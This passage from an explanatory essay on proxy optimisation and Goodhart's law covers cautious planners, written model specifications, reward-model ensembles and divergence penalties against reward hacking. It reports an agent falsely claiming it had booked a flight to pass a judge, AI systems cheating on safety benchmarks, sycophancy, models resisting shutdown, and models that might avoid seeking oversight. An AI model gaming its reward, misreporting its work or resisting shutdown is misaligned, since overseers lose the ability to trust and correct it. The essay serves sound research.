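The average value of sedation is about 4.6 and that of lunch is 3.9, so a machine that maximised the average would still sedate everyone. Uncertainty helps only if the machine is also cautious. A cautious machine judges each option by its worst possible result, which is 1 for lunch and −1 for sedation, so it serves lunch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of planner in simulations, where a robot mostly avoided lava, a terrain its designer had not anticipated.

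Unlike Bostrom's failed patches, this method deals with some failures that nobody foresaw. But the same caution would make the machine reject a new kind of physiotherapy that the designer hadn't pictured. The method also needs a record of the situations she had in mind and a list of possible goals that includes the right one. If she was wrong even about those situations, for example because half the smiles at lunch were only polite, the machine starts from bad evidence.

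### Asking a model what people meant

A language model might supply the missing list of goals. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design* and now works at Google DeepMind, recalled worrying years earlier that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. A current model can predict that people would want to keep it. Dragan now worries that developers have no reliable way to extract this knowledge from the model and make it the objective. They still train models on rewards learned from human feedback.

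Simply asking the model is promising, she said, but the answers aren't stable yet. She asked a model to suppose that it had to make people experience happiness and that improving their lives was hard and costly, then asked whether it would do something that merely made people think they were happy. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model said no because the happiness would be fake. When she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes. A machine that maximised the model's approval could search for whichever wording got a yes.

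Dragan also wants training to reward models for asking people to oversee important decisions. If a model wrongly believes it is doing what people want, it has no reason to hide its plans, and its questions would give people a chance to correct it. But a model might avoid asking if it knows people would object.

### Writing the goal down

Developers now also write long descriptions of how they want a model to behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one that includes more explanation of the reasons behind it. In documents like these, developers can write "care about the user's long-term wellbeing" without defining wellbeing in code, which Bostrom's programmer could not do.

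The specification has no effect until developers use it to train a model. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one way to do this in 2022. A model answers a question, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model to recall the relevant parts of a written policy and reason about them before it answers. A second model that can read the policy grades the answers, and the grades become the reward.

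In both procedures, the trained model maximises another model's judgement that it has complied, which is also a proxy. When the daughter asks whether to stop visiting her mother, the judge can read the reply but can't observe the mother. A reply full of warm language about everyone's long-term wellbeing may score well whether or not it helps anyone. The customer-service judge in the last section similarly passed an agent that claimed to have booked a flight but hadn't.

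The text can also be unclear. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested twelve leading models on a very large number of invented situations in which two reasonable principles conflict. The models behaved very differently in more than 70,000 cases, and strong disagreement often pointed to a contradiction or gap in the written specification. Models acting as judges also disagreed fairly often about whether an answer complied. More precise wording would help, but a longer specification gives the system more wording to exploit, which was Hibbard's complaint about laws.

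A clear rule does not ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update in April 2025. But people can at least check a model's behaviour against a written goal, which they cannot do with a reward model's millions of parameters.

### Changing the proxy as it fails

If no specification captures the whole goal, designers can still limit the damage by changing what the machine maximises before it goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out a rule for when to change it. They define the sensitivity of a feature as

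sensitivity = (value gained from a little more of the feature) / (resources that a little more of it uses)

The more sensitive a feature is, the more benefit it currently gives for the resources it uses. Under their rule, the machine trades the least sensitive feature for the most sensitive one while keeping everything else fixed, then chooses a new pair.

The example of the recommendation website shows how well this can work. The limit applies to the squares of the website's four features, so raising a feature at level s by one point uses about 2s units. The feature's sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which means that a unit always adds the most to the lowest feature.

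| After trading | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Diversity for revenue | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Wellbeing for engagement | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue for engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity for wellbeing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Four proxies, each covering only two features, brought the site to the best possible result, but maximising revenue and engagement throughout left it worse off than at the start.

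The machine must keep the other features fixed, which is hard to arrange because it means leaving alone a large number of things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can drop this requirement if the proxy covers the most sensitive features and the machine never wastes resources. Designers can then be sure of some improvement, though not of reaching the best result. Without either condition, a machine might destroy a great deal of community wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only instruction guaranteed to do no harm would be to switch off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, which is hard to arrange too.

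Neth objects that people who could follow the rule would not need a proxy. Any feature may be included in the proxy at some point, so they must be able to measure every feature, including the ones they left out because they couldn't measure them. Sensitivity is a change in true value, so they must be able to measure such changes too.

This criticism is right about the proof but slightly undervalues the idea. Choosing the next pair only requires judging which feature gives the most benefit for the resources it uses and which gives the least. The care home's manager can often see that the residents are well fed and lonely without a scale for measuring either, and she can tell the system to work on visits for a while. Neth himself agrees that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid the harm.

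### Stopping when things get worse

A less demanding strategy is to let the machine maximise the best available proxy, stop it when life starts to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. Neth calls this chill optimisation. People need to know only whether things are improving or declining, not by how much. The strategy is not guaranteed to reach the best outcome or even to beat the starting point, since a bad proxy may do harm immediately.

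Even the direction of change can be hard to determine. Suppose a doctor gives 20 randomly chosen residents a score out of 10 each month, and residents' scores typically differ from the average by about 2 points. The difference between two monthly averages will then vary by about 0.6 points by chance, so she could not reliably distinguish a real decline of half a point from chance variation. To detect it with reasonable confidence, she would need to examine about 130 residents a month.

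Neth points out that the harm may also arrive late, after the system has gone much further. People would also have to work out whether the system caused it, and they might switch off a system that was doing good because something else had made life worse. The strategy works only if people can switch the system off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

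Designers can avoid some of this by deciding in advance when to stop training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues showed how to stop early enough to guarantee that the true reward has not started to fall. Their method doesn't require measuring the true reward during training, but it does require an upper limit on how far the proxy could differ from it. Setting a high limit to be cautious stops training sooner and gives up some real improvement. Nobody knows what the limit should be for happiness.

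### Using several proxies at once

A system that has to score well on several measures can't succeed by gaming just one. The care home could score each afternoon by the lowest of three ratings, for smiles, voices and physical activity. The footage of laughing strangers might score 96 for smiles but would score very low for activity.

How much this helps depends on whether the measures fail on the same cases. If each one wrongly accepts one counterfeit in 100, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one counterfeit in a million. If all three were trained on the same photographs, they might all accept nearly one in 100. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in a version of the overoptimisation experiments, using several reward models that differed only in their random starting points. Optimising the lowest of their scores greatly reduced overoptimisation. Later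 that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake.

More recent work uses several measures of a model's conduct. In a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once, covering ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these failures while largely preserving the model's abilities. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the AI systems had not optimised for, and to models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that the methods were not simply tailored to the tests. However, the AI systems cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data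 that imitated a benchmark or by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Neth objects that every proxy in a set can leave out the same thing. Smiles, voices and activity don't show whether a resident's daughter visits. Adding measures helps prevent the faking of measurable things, but it doesn't help with anything people can't measure.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

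Developers can also penalise a system for behaving differently from an earlier version of itself. Goldilocks' Law limits optimisation this way, and the method is common in chatbot training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. Calculating it requires the probabilities that each model gives to its answers, but no measurement of wellbeing. Developers who use this penalty are assuming that the old behaviour was acceptable.

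Gao and colleagues included such a penalty in some of their overoptimisation experiments. It did not improve the true score for a given distance from the original model, and it acted much like stopping early.

If the score's errors have heavy tails, the penalty may not restrain the system even that much. Kwa and colleagues proved this, and a small example shows why. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a useless answer that the reward model scores at a million, and that its other answers score around zero. Training raises this chance to one in a thousand. With q as the old chance and p as the new one, the penalty is about

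p × (ln(p/q) − 1) = 0.001 × (ln(10⁹) − 1) ≈ 0.02

The average score has risen by 1,000 for a penalty of 0.02. The other 999 answers in every thousand are the same as before, so the model is no more useful. With rarer and larger errors, the average can rise more for a smaller penalty. If an answer scoring 100 million originally had a one in 10¹⁶ chance of appearing, raising that chance to one in 10,000 would add 10,000 to the average score for a penalty of about 0.003.

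The penalty works when errors have light tails. If the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with its size, an answer scoring a million has an original probability of about e^(−1,000,000). Raising that probability to one in a thousand would add a penalty of about 1,000, which is as large as the gain. Kwa and colleagues found some sign of light tails, so this failure may be uncommon in practice.

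A different penalty closes much of the loophole. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) recommends the chi-squared divergence, which grows with p²/q and so becomes large when something almost impossible becomes merely rare. In the first example it would be about a million instead of 0.02. The paper also compares the situations the old and new systems end up in, not just their individual actions, because a small change in what a system does can have large consequences. In several simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic management, this method prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty.

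Developers can also apply a penalty only where they want behaviour to stay the same. *Selective Generalization* (July 2025) compares seven ways of teaching a model something narrow without spoiling its behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, the model was taught to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers had only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the rest of its behaviour. Mixing these into the training data was not enough. In the care home, the designers could let the system experiment freely with lunch but penalise any change in how it uses the medicine cabinet. They would have to know in advance that the danger lay in the medicine cabinet.
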